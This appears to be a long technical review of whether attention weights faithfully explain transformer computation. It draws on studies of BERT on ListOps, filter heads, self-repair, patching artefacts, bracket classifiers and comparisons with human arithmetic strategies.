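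One intervention replaces an input number with a random one. Replacing *a* or *b* changed the predicted first operation in 62% to 74% of cases, and replacing *c* or *d* changed the predicted second operation in 69% to 79%. Replacing *u* changed either prediction in at most 3% of cases. But any model that had learned the task would ignore *u* when predicting the operations, because *u* contains no information about them. This control shows that the model uses the right inputs, but it doesn't show how the model uses them.

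Ablating one decoder head was more informative about the model's internals. It reduced accuracy from 69% to 47% on the unseen pair, but by only 1.7 points on familiar pairs. The head evidently matters more for the unseen pair, though this result comes from one trained model and only one such pair.

In a separate experiment on rows of binary cells, Gray patched clean activations into runs with corrupted inputs. Recovery was at least 98.6% at every stage, even before the first layer. High recovery there can't be used to locate a computation, because restoring the vectors at that point just restores the input.

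### Heads that filter lists

Attention was a more reliable guide in a much larger model. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B lists of items followed by a question, such as which item is a fruit. At the last token, certain heads in the middle layers attended to the item that answered the question.

To test this, the researchers changed only a head's query, the vector it compares with the items' keys. Suppose the model has to find the vehicle among a bus, a plum and a scarf. If they replace the head's query with one from a prompt that asked for a fruit in a different list, the head attends to the plum. When they replaced the queries of 79 heads together, the model chose the item that fitted the other prompt's question in 86.3% of cases.

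They also swapped the keys of two items. The model then chose the item that had received the matching key in 78.3% of cases, even though the item itself didn't fit the question. Together, the two interventions show that the pattern arises from a query that specifies what to look for and keys that describe the items.

In the ablation, the last token could attend only to the start token in the chosen heads. The table gives accuracy on questions that the intact model answered correctly.

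| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model depends on these heads to select an item, but hardly at all to check whether one exists. Attention should also be easiest to interpret when the model is selecting an item, because the answer is already in the input.

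Putting the question before the list changed the model's procedure. Transplanting the query now had almost no effect, apparently because the model can check each item as it reads and store a mark in that item's hidden state. When the researchers added this mark to the wrong item, the model chose that item. A decoder might do something similar with ListOps, where the operator comes before its arguments. For example, it could mark a digit as the largest so far. A late attention pattern that picked out the answer would then show only that the model retrieved a result it had computed earlier.

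### Components that make up for a loss

Sharma, Rogers and colleagues patched many heads at once because changing a single head often had too little effect. Other filter heads and backup mechanisms can counteract the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported the same problem with whole layers, finding that after one attention layer was removed, another had a larger effect.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by subtraction. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components made up the other 0.3. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a head was unimportant. Katzy and colleagues saw accuracy rise after they switched off some heads.

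A model can compensate for a deleted head, an effect called self-repair, without having a backup component that activates only when the head is gone. Suppose a head adds 3 to the correct answer's score, and a later component always subtracts a third of whatever the head adds. Deleting the head removes both the 3 it added and the 1 that was subtracted, so the score falls by only 2. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair in one GPT-2 Small task to two heads that normally lower the correct name's score, and lower it less when other heads stop promoting that name.

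Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They studied true-or-false questions in four language models and gradually changed the signal in one or two important neurons. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those had already opposed the signal before the change. The evidence comes mostly from one kind of question, so it doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere.

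Their scale also shows why setting a component to zero isn't neutral. For a pair of matching true and false statements, they define the dose of an ablation as

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where *v* is the new activation, *m* is the average of the activations on the two statements, and Δ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 gives it the opposite statement's value. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−4), or −2. The neuron then signals "false" twice as strongly as it does on the false statement.

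### States the model never reaches by itself

Patched states can also be unnatural, even when all their parts come from real runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. If the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

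Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But it can activate a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, and this pathway may produce the answer the researcher predicted.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers could detect this by planting extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the normal test prompts, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions succeeded only because of them. Two common measures of how far a patched state lies from natural ones detected these false successes poorly, scoring at most 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

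Methods that search for a successful intervention were especially vulnerable. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of one such method's successes came mainly from the planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of this problem. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when the search excluded the directions most likely to carry the real information. Liu and Chen's check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range.

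The ListOps patch doesn't involve a search, and the state at MIN comes from a real run. The combination is still unnatural, because MIN holds a 7 while the digits in its list are 9 and 4, and no input could produce that mismatch in a model that solves the list correctly. A stray pathway might produce a 7 once by chance, but it is much less likely to produce the right answer for every donor expression, including the 3 that neither run would give by itself.

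## Can a reading of attention predict behaviour on new inputs?

A reading of attention can sometimes predict behaviour on new inputs. In one family of bracket classifiers, attention patterns on familiar strings predicted fairly well which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar ones. In two other cases, researchers who had worked out a model's procedure could predict which inputs would make it fail. Ballout and colleagues' two predictions for BERT are weaker evidence, because other explanations predict the same results.

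Prediction is an attractive test because a heatmap alone commits researchers to little. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They repeat Leavitt and Morcos's earlier criticism that attention heatmaps often help researchers build intuitions without producing a falsifiable claim.

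### Longer expressions

Ballout and colleagues reasoned that if BERT solves nested lists hierarchically, a model trained on short expressions should also work on longer ones. They fine-tuned BERT on expressions of 20 to 50 tokens and tested it at three lengths. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the results for the models trained on long expressions.

| Training length | Test length | Modified task | Usual ListOps operators |
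|---|---|---|---|
| 20–50 | 20–50 | 99.9% | 68.0% |
| 20–50 | 50–200 | 76.1% | 47.2% |
| 20–50 | 200–400 | 52.5% | 30.1% |
| 200–400 | 200–400 | 95.1% | 61.6% |

They conclude that the model generalises, since even 52.5% is far above the 10% they expect from random guessing. But 10% is a very low bar for this task. Suppose that the four operators of the modified task are equally common, that the outer list has five items, and that 30% of these are lists of five digits. A MAX expression then has the answer 9 about 46% of the time, and a MIN expression has the answer 0 just as often. Some rules that never evaluate an inner list do much better than 10%:

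| Rule | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer 9 | 17% |
| Answer 0 if the first operator is MIN, and 9 otherwise | 29% |
| Answer 9 for MAX, 0 for MIN, the first digit in the string for FIRST and the last for LAST | 64% |

Expressions of 200 to 400 tokens are much larger than this, so the figures are only a guide. But longer lists make MAX even more likely to return 9 and MIN even more likely to return 0, and the last rule would probably beat BERT's 52.5%.

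Length alone does not explain the loss of accuracy, because BERT can reach 95.1% on long expressions after training on them. On the modified task, the model trained on short expressions beat the 10% baseline by half as much as the model trained on long ones. On ListOps, it beat the baseline by about two fifths as much. A model that had learned a fully general procedure would have nearly matched the one trained on long expressions.

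This doesn't refute the hierarchical reading either, because the model might have a suitable procedure but fail to track positions in longer inputs. BERT learned its vectors for later positions from text, and fine-tuning on short inputs doesn't train it to use them on lists. Longer expressions also tend to have more levels, and the reading of BERT's layers, with inner answers in layer 10 and the final answer by layer 12, seems to leave few layers for repeated rounds of replacement. Taken literally, it predicts errors on deep expressions. Success or failure on long inputs can't test a reading that is compatible with both.

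A sharper test would hold the length at, say, 100 tokens and vary the depth. It would also help to analyse attention in the same model whose behaviour is tested. The attention analysis apparently used the model trained on long expressions, while the length test used models trained on short ones, and these models may have learned different procedures.

### Training only layer 10

The attention patterns in layer 10 looked cleaner than those in layer 12, so Ballout and colleagues tried fine-tuning one layer at a time. They froze the rest of BERT, except for the normalisation parameters in every layer, which left about 7 million parameters to train. Training layer 10 gave 86.1% on the modified task, compared with 80.8% for layer 12. On the usual ListOps operators, the figures were 54.5% and 52.8%.

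They conclude from this that layer 10 is "the optimal layer to unfreeze", but they compared only two of the twelve layers, and layer 8 or 9 might have done better. The 1.7-point gap on ListOps is also small enough to be due to chance, since the sampling error of such a difference is about 1.6 points with 2,000 test expressions. The 5.3-point gap on the modified task is too large for sampling error to explain, although a second training run might change it.

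Training layer 10 could also work better than training layer 12 simply because layer 10 is further from the output. A change in layer 10 can spread through two more layers before the model answers. A change in layer 12 has no later layer to act on, and if the classifier reads only [CLS], it can affect the answer only through that position. If this explanation is right, any layer somewhat below the top should beat layer 12, whatever its heatmap looks like. Training each layer in turn, with several runs per layer, would separate the two explanations. Accuracy should peak at layer 10 if that layer matters because it finds the inner answers, but layers 8 and 9 should do about as well if it matters because of its depth below the output.

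The experiment also raises a difficulty for the reading of layer 6, which seemed to sort the digits into their lists in the fully trained model. When Ballout and colleagues trained only layer 10, the attention and feed-forward weights of layer 6 never changed, yet the model still reached 86.1%. Perhaps BERT already groups tokens well enough before fine-tuning, or the partly trained model solves the task differently. Training only the normalisation parameters and the classifier would show how much training layer 10 contributed.

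### Two rules that fit the same training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly, so a prediction of how a model will classify new strings could easily fail. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones when the string is read from left to right.

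| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | valid | valid | training data |
| `())))(` | invalid | invalid | training data |
| `))((` | valid | invalid | new test only |

A model that counts should accept all 1,000 new strings like the last one, while a model that checks nesting should reject them all. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so we can't tell from that accuracy which rule a model has learned.

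The models had one to three layers and two or four heads per layer, and were trained with one of three levels of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. For each combination, Li and colleagues trained 15 models with different starting weights and data orders. When tested on the new strings, 66 of the 270 models accepted all of them, 28 rejected at least 90%, and the rest fell in between. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule.

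Eighteen one-layer models accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This rule would be right only about 75% of the time on familiar strings, so the models must have relied on something else there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it on familiar data. All 18 were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network. Even a perfect account of how such a model handles familiar inputs would give the wrong prediction for new ones.

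### Heads that track nesting

The models give their answer at an end token, so Li and colleagues looked at the attention from that token back to the brackets. They compared it with the running depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. These two strings could both occur in the training data:

```
string A     (   )   )   )   )   (
depth        1   0  -1  -2  -3  -2

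string B     )   (   (   (   )   (
depth       -1   0   1   2   1   2
```

A position with negative depth violates the nesting rule. A head tracks violations on a string if a single threshold on its attention weights separates the violations from the other positions. Suppose the end token gives weights of 0.05 and 0.04 to the first two brackets of string A and 0.2 to each of the other four, so that a threshold of 0.1 separates the two groups. A hierarchical head tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

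Nearly all the hierarchical heads were one of two types. A violation-detecting head gives more weight to violations, which are positions 3 to 6 in string A and position 1 in string B. A sign-matching head's weighting depends on the sign of the string's final depth. It favours the violations in string A, which ends at a negative depth, and positions 2 to 6 in string B, which ends at a positive depth. Among the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

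Li and colleagues found these heads using only familiar strings, then checked whether their presence predicted behaviour on new ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head, so the test missed the rest. Such misses are expected, since Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can track nesting with uniform attention.

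A separate test measured how well a predictor could use various kinds of information to rank models it had not been fitted on. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen non-nesting model, so 0.5 is chance.

| Information used | Random held-out models | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
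| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers and heads, weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar models are available for comparison, the training settings predict the rule better than attention does. Attention becomes useful when the settings are new, because the settings alone then predict the rule barely better than chance.

The middle row casts doubt on the idea that understanding the heads made the prediction possible. The five statistics include the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. None of them is defined in terms of nesting, yet they predicted the rule at least as well as the hierarchical heads did. The heads have the advantage that a person can see why they might be related to nesting, but attention evidently also contains predictive information outside the patterns people can interpret.

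### A pattern that predicts a rule and works against it

To test whether the models used these patterns, Li and colleagues replaced the attention in every head with equal weights. Accuracy on the new strings fell in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help apply the nesting rule. But it rose in models with sign-matching heads, even though the sign-matching pattern was a good predictor that a model would follow the rule.

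Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they work on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. A malfunction could result from how the heads are defined. Every new string ends at depth 0, so a sign-matching head attends to the positions that don't violate the rule, which in a valid string is every position. The head may therefore gather much the same information from `))((` as from a valid string, and push the model towards accepting the invalid one.

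However, the result depends on which strings are used to classify the heads. For the ablation comparison, Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they used behaviour on familiar strings instead, as in the prediction test, removing the patterns tended to lower accuracy for both types of head. This is probably partly because heads can change their behaviour. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones.

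Results on familiar strings barely predicted these effects. Equal weights reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects of ablation on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. This is expected, because counting is enough to classify every familiar string and a head with equal weights can count. A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered.

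In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained 79 language models to turn English statements into questions. Heads that picked out the main auxiliary verb predicted which models would move the correct verb in new sentences, but removing these heads' attention patterns changed almost nothing.

### Predictive and faithful readings

A predictive reading only has to identify something that correlates with a behaviour, whereas a faithful reading has to describe the computation that produces it. The sign-matching heads can be useful for predicting behaviour even if they don't reveal that computation. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where a correlation can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without establishing causation.

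Such signs come from comparing many models, and they may not carry over to models trained differently. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) estimated how each training string in the same bracket task affects the two solutions. They found that the most influential strings were nearly nested or had nearly equal counts. Changing how often such strings occurred in training shifted the share of models that learned each solution.

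Some evidence suggests that internal comparisons can also rank much larger models. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) studied 48 image classifiers. For each class of object, they extracted the part of the network responsible for recognising it. They scored a classifier higher when these parts stayed similar across image styles and differed between classes. The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on held-out styles, compared with 0.58 for a common measure based on hidden activations. The link between the score and accuracy on new styles is partly an assumption, which these correlations support but don't prove.

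The bracket experiment also suggests how attention in BERT might be used to predict its behaviour. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of BERT on expressions where inner-first reduction and the flat rule from earlier give the same answer, and measure how often layer 10 in each copy picks out the values of the inner lists. They could then test the copies on expressions where the two give different answers, such as `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4] 3]`. If the copies whose layer 10 picked out these values most often were also right more often, the pattern would at least help predict which copies answer such expressions correctly.

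### Simplified attention on deeper strings

A reading of attention always leaves something out, and the omission may matter only on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues measured this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) by turning simplified readings into working models. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. These transformers seemed to use the depth lookup described earlier, with the second layer attending to the last unmatched opening bracket.

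One simplification kept only a few dimensions of the second layer's queries and keys, as researchers often do when they plot such vectors. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements of brackets that had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's, so anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalized.

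Another simplification is closer to how people read a heatmap. Friedman and colleagues gave all the weight to the token with the highest score, which is like looking only at the brightest cell in each row. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements but not on strings with more than ten levels, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. The original sometimes failed even when it gave the correct bracket its largest weight, because other tokens received too much of the remaining attention. Someone looking only at the brightest cells would have missed the cause of these errors.

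Both simplifications would have passed a test on familiar data. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how models develop during training, warns that such tests can create an "illusion of understanding". It argues that a claim about a model's internals should predict when the model will generalise, when it will fail, and what would change the result.

### A shortcut for adding one

In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) identified a specific failure in small encoder-decoder transformers trained to add 1 to a binary number. The recursive method starts with the last digit. If it is 0, it becomes 1. If it is 1, it becomes 0, and the method repeats the same step on the rest of the number.

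In the last decoder layer, Zhang and colleagues found what they call a recursion head. Once the model has written the last digit before the final run of 0s, this head keeps attending to that digit. The name and the pattern both suggest recursion, but further tests pointed to a simpler procedure. When the researchers corrupted digits that the model had already written, it could still complete the number. When they changed the position vector of the digit before the run, the model began to write a 1 followed by 0s at the next step. It was relying mostly on positions, and Zhang and colleagues reconstructed this procedure:

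```
1011   copy the 1, write 1, fill up with 00    1100   correct
 111   no 0 to turn into 1                     1000   needed
```

The model finds the last 0, copies everything before it, writes a 1 in its place and fills the remaining positions with 0s. This works unless the number consists entirely of 1s, because then there is no 0 to replace and the answer needs an extra digit. The model failed on every such number.

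The summary of the study says that the reconstruction correctly predicts 91% of failures, but in the detailed results, 91% is the share of failures in which the model's answer was one 0 too short, for instance 100 instead of 1000. Zhang and colleagues trace this error to the flaw in the procedure. The model failed in 100% of the cases where the reconstruction predicted failure. They also mention noticing that the model failed near the maximum depth of recursion, so it isn't clear that they made the prediction before seeing any of the errors.

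Ordinary test accuracy would hardly reveal the flaw. The largest training set covered the numbers from 1 to 131,072, of which only 17 consist entirely of 1s in binary. A model could get all 17 wrong and still score 99.99% on that range.

In *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, a longer version of the study, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) repeated the rare cases many times in the training data. Accuracy on those cases improved greatly, and accuracy on other numbers changed little. This fits their explanation, although extra training examples might help with a rare failure whatever its cause. The first hypothesis came from the attention maps, but the prediction came from the experiments that changed digits and positions.

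### A bracket counter that long lists defeat

Gao and colleagues could predict errors from a mechanism they had traced connection by connection. The weight-sparse bracket counter described earlier outputs one closing bracket or two depending on whether an average over all preceding tokens passes a threshold.

An average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. The figures below are invented, with each opening bracket counting as 1 and a threshold of 0.15:

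| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |

The mechanism therefore predicts two kinds of error, and Gao and colleagues found both. When they made a nested list long enough, the full model closed it with a single bracket. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. The errors on long lists also varied with the strength of the internal depth signal, as expected if dilution causes them.

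These predictions are more specific than the one about BERT and longer expressions because they include the wrong answer the model will give. One of them concerns a comment that has no bearing on the list. The counting head's nearly uniform heatmap would not have suggested either error. The work took about a day per mechanism, on models that need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability.

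Ordinary dense models of similar ability, whose mechanisms Gao and colleagues had not traced, also made errors on long lists. These models may average over brackets in the same way. But long inputs can cause errors for many reasons, so the errors are weaker evidence about the dense models' mechanism than the matching internal signal is about the sparse model's.

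## Is the inferred strategy human-like?

The BERT study can't show whether the inferred strategy is human-like, because it contains no human data. Ballout and colleagues compared the model with a worked example that they call the standard process for solving a ListOps expression. They end by proposing a psychological study of the methods that different people use on ListOps. Research on human arithmetic partly supports their account, since people tend to start with the innermost operation. But people also work through operations one at a time and take shortcuts when they notice them.

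### Three meanings of "human-like"

A model can be human-like in giving the same answers as a person, reaching the same intermediate results, or taking the same steps in the same order. It can match a person in one of these ways but not another. *Spontaneously spotting and applying shortcuts in arithmetic* (2014) uses the sum 4 + 7 + 6. One child might add from left to right and get 11, then 17. Another might notice that 6 and 4 make 10 and then add the 7. Both children reach the same answer through different intermediate results. In `[MAX [MIN 5 3] [MIN 8 6]]`, two people could both find the 3 and the 6, but in opposite orders.

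The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level covers the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Whether a model gives the same answers as people is a computational-level question, which researchers can settle without looking inside the model. The claims about intermediate results and their order belong to the algorithmic level. Nobody in this debate argues that BERT resembles a brain at the implementational level.

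Attention weights are most useful for testing whether the model computes the same intermediate results as a person. If the value of each inner list stands out in the layer 10 attention weights, and interventions confirm that later layers use those values, the model shares some of these results with a person who evaluates the expression from the inside out.

Order is harder to infer from attention weights. Layers run in a fixed sequence, so a value that the model uses in layer 10 was available before layer 12, but there is no order within a layer. The layer-10 heatmap in the BERT study highlights the values of several inner lists together. Taken at face value, this is evidence that the model doesn't follow the human order, because a person would probably find those values one after another.

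### What people do with nested arithmetic

The most detailed human evidence comes from eye-tracking. In *Eye gaze reveals a fast, parallel extraction of the syntax of arithmetic*, Schneider, Maruyama and colleagues (2012) recorded the fixations (brief pauses of the gaze on one spot) of 35 adults as they solved short arithmetic expressions in their heads. In the first of three experiments, 13 of them solved 144 expressions, such as ((3 + 2) − 1) + 4 and 4 + (1 − (3 + 2)), and said each answer aloud.

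| | Innermost operation on the left | Innermost operation on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 4.62 s | 5.55 s |
| Wrong answers | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Fixations | 11.8 | 14.2 |

The first fixation usually fell slightly left of the centre for every type of expression. The gaze then tended to move to the innermost operation and from there outwards, even when this meant going from right to left. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people grasp the structure of an expression almost at a glance, after a brief bias towards the left. Expressions with the innermost operation on the right also led to negative numbers more often, which is a second explanation for the extra errors.

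People tended to follow this order, but not strictly. The correlation between the order of fixations and the level of nesting averaged 0.51 for expressions that start on the left and 0.25 for those that start on the right. Still, people followed the brackets even when the brackets didn't affect the answer. For 2 + (3 + (4 − 1)), their gaze followed nearly the same path as in expressions where the brackets do matter.

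This is good evidence that inner-first reduction is a human strategy, at least for expressions like these. Each expression has only one operation ready to solve at any moment, so the study can't show what people do when several inner lists are ready, which is the usual situation in ListOps.

When brackets don't mark the structure, the habit of reading from left to right has more influence. In *Math Structure Biases Attention During Arithmetic Problem Solving*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track the gaze of 119 students. Each expression had four numbers and three operators, one of which was a multiplication or division that had to come first. Students took 811 milliseconds on average to look at this operator when it was on the left and 1,153 milliseconds when it was on the right. An earlier laboratory study with the same expressions found a larger difference, 420 versus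 1,220 milliseconds. Webcams are less precise, which may account for the smaller effect.

People also make order-of-operations errors caused by spacing, which BERT cannot make. Landy and Goldstone, whose experiments Schneider and colleagues discuss, found that people are likely to add first and answer 25 to 2 + 3 × 5 when the 2 and the 3 are close together. BERT receives a sequence of tokens without the width of the gaps between them.

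Gaze is only an indirect record of thought, much as attention weights are of a model's computation. *Looking into the Calculating Mind* (Goettfried and Zamarian, 2025) reviews an experiment in which people heard simple sums while looking at a blank screen. Their eyes still moved, going further to the right for larger numbers.

### When a shortcut is the human method

People don't always carry out every step of inner-first reduction. In `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 8 [MED 9 3 8] 9]]`, the full procedure gives a median of 8, then a minimum of 8, then a maximum of 9. A person who knows that no digit exceeds 9 can stop on seeing the 9 directly under MAX. A model that solved both inner lists anyway would be following the procedure more closely than many people would.

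*Spontaneous Usage of Different Shortcuts Based on the Commutativity Principle* (2013) provides evidence that people look for such shortcuts in ordinary sums. Participants added three numbers while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze. On ordinary problems, they looked at the numbers in order. When the two outer numbers added up to ten, they looked at all three early on but focused more on the outer two, as we would expect if they planned to add those first.

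People may follow the written structure by default and abandon it when the saving is large and easy to see. This would reconcile stopping at a 9 under MAX with the finding that people follow brackets that make no difference. Ignoring those brackets would have saved no work, since all three operations still had to be done, but stopping at a 9 saves nearly all the work. No study described here tests this explanation on ListOps.

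Whether a shortcut makes BERT less human-like depends on the shortcut. Stopping at the 9 is always correct, but the flat rule, which applies the outer operator to every digit, gives wrong answers that a person who understands brackets would rarely give.

### One step at a time or several at once

In their third experiment, Schneider and colleagues tested whether people carry out the operations one by one. Nine people solved complete expressions as well as each operation on its own, such as 3 + 2 or 5 − 1. The researchers compared how long people looked at each level of an expression with how long they took to do the same kind of operation on its own. The two times rose at nearly the same rate, with a slope of 0.94, where 1 would be an exact match. We would expect this if people finish one operation before starting the next.

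A transformer doesn't have to solve lists one at a time, and the Neural Data Router solved separate lists in parallel. The number of steps such a model needs depends mainly on how deeply the lists are nested, while the number a person needs depends on how many lists there are.

Compare these two expressions:

```
[MAX [MIN 5 3] [MIN 8 6]]
[MAX [MIN 5 3] [MIN 8 6] [MIN 7 4] [MIN 9 2]]
```

A person who solves one list at a time needs three steps for the first and five for the second. A model that solves all the ready lists together needs two rounds for either. Both can produce the same intermediate results in a different order, so evidence for the second claim doesn't also support the third.

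### Difficulty compared across layers

A few studies have compared transformers with people or animals more directly, though none of them used nested lists. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) asked whether the changes from layer to layer in a model resemble changes in human thinking over time. They tested 18 language models and two vision models on six kinds of task, including naming capitals, classifying animals, judging syllogisms and recognising objects.

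They converted each layer's hidden state into a prediction, as if the model had to answer at that point. They recorded the layer from which the predictions consistently favoured the correct answer, and how strongly earlier predictions had favoured a tempting wrong one. For the capital of Illinois, for example, the correct answer is Springfield and the tempting wrong one is Chicago. On questions like this, a mid-sized model with 13 billion parameters favoured the wrong city in its middle layers and the right one in later layers. The smallest model favoured the wrong city throughout, and the largest favoured the right one.

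The human measures included accuracy, response times, corrections while typing and the path of the mouse towards an answer. In many comparisons, adding information from the model's layers to its final output improved predictions of these measures. Larger models did not always predict them better.

Hu and colleagues compare summaries of the whole process, which goes further than comparing answers but doesn't establish that people and models share intermediate results or steps. They say that they do not aim to match particular layers with particular moments in human thought. The same questions can be hard for two different procedures. For example, a plausible wrong answer is likely to slow almost any method that compares answers.

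The same limitation applies to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. MIT News describes research by de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues in which the problems that took people longest also led the models to write the most. Arithmetic problems were the least demanding for both, and a set of visual puzzles was the most demanding. The match is only in the amount of work, which people and models could do in different ways.

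### Teaching arithmetic with human methods

Qiu, Li and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (July 2026). They gave small transformers three aids modelled on human learning and measured whether accuracy improved. The first was to write the answer backwards, so that the product of 57257 × 2, 114514, becomes 415411 and the model starts with the units, as people do on paper. The second was to write out intermediate products or remainders. The third was to add layers, which the researchers treat as the counterpart of greater mental capacity.

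| Aids used | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Reversed answer | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| More layers | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Written steps | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| Reversed answer and more layers | 99.9% | 30.1% |
| Written steps and more layers | 99.3% | 100% |

These figures are for problems in which both numbers have several digits. With all three aids, multiplication reached 100%.

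Qiu and colleagues suggest that transformers may share cognitive processes with human learners. A simpler explanation is that people and transformers may benefit from working in the same order because of how arithmetic works. In multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on carries from the digits to its right, so starting with the units makes the task easier for anything that writes one digit at a time. Long division starts with the highest digit, and reversing the answer lowered accuracy on that task.

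The study had no human participants. The written steps were part of the training data, so the model did not choose them. The results show that a transformer can learn to use human intermediate results, in a human order, when its training data includes them. BERT received only expressions and final answers, so we can't assume that it found the same steps.

### Attention and gaze in Pac-Man

The study closest in method to the BERT study compares a transformer with monkeys. Lin, Li and Yang (2024), in *Self-Attention in Transformer Networks Explains Monkeys' Gaze Pattern in Pac-Man Game*, trained a transformer with two layers of two heads to predict which way a monkey would turn at a junction. It was right 87.7% of the time. They then used attention rollout, the method described earlier for combining weights across layers, to see which parts of the maze influenced the prediction, and compared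 these with where two monkeys had looked, information the model had not received.

Lin and colleagues divided the maze into patches and ranked them by attention. Higher-ranked patches were closer to the monkey's gaze on average, with a correlation of 0.9995. Before calculating this correlation, they averaged the distances for each rank over many game situations, which removes most of the variation between situations. The correlation therefore shows a very regular average trend, but it doesn't mean that attention predicts each glance almost perfectly.

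Other checks were more informative. The model's attention matched the monkeys' gaze better than when the researchers shuffled the attention among patches that contained objects, so a shared preference for objects over empty corridors doesn't fully explain the match. Attention also predicted the monkeys' gaze better than ten people did, but those people had marked the places they thought most relevant to the next decision, which is not quite the same as predicting where a monkey will look.

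Lin and colleagues show that a model trained to reproduce a monkey's choices can use much the same information as the monkey. That bears on the first claim and comes close to addressing the second, but the places a monkey looks are inputs to its decision, not intermediate results. The study doesn't test the order of steps, because rollout merges the layers and the analysis pools all the glances made on the way to a junction. The model's training also differs importantly from BERT's, because it learned from the monkeys' choices, including their mistakes, whereas BERT learned from correct answers.

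### A test that could separate the strategies

A decisive comparison would give people and models the same expressions, chosen so that different strategies lead to different times or errors. For example, changing the 7 to a 9 in `[MAX 2 7 [MIN 8 [MED 9 3 8] 9]]` makes the inner lists irrelevant, because 9 is the largest digit. Someone who always works from the inside out should still take about as long, while someone who stops at the 9 should answer much faster. Adding more inner lists at the same depth would test the order of work, since it should slow a person who solves one list at a time but adds no rounds for a model that solves them together.

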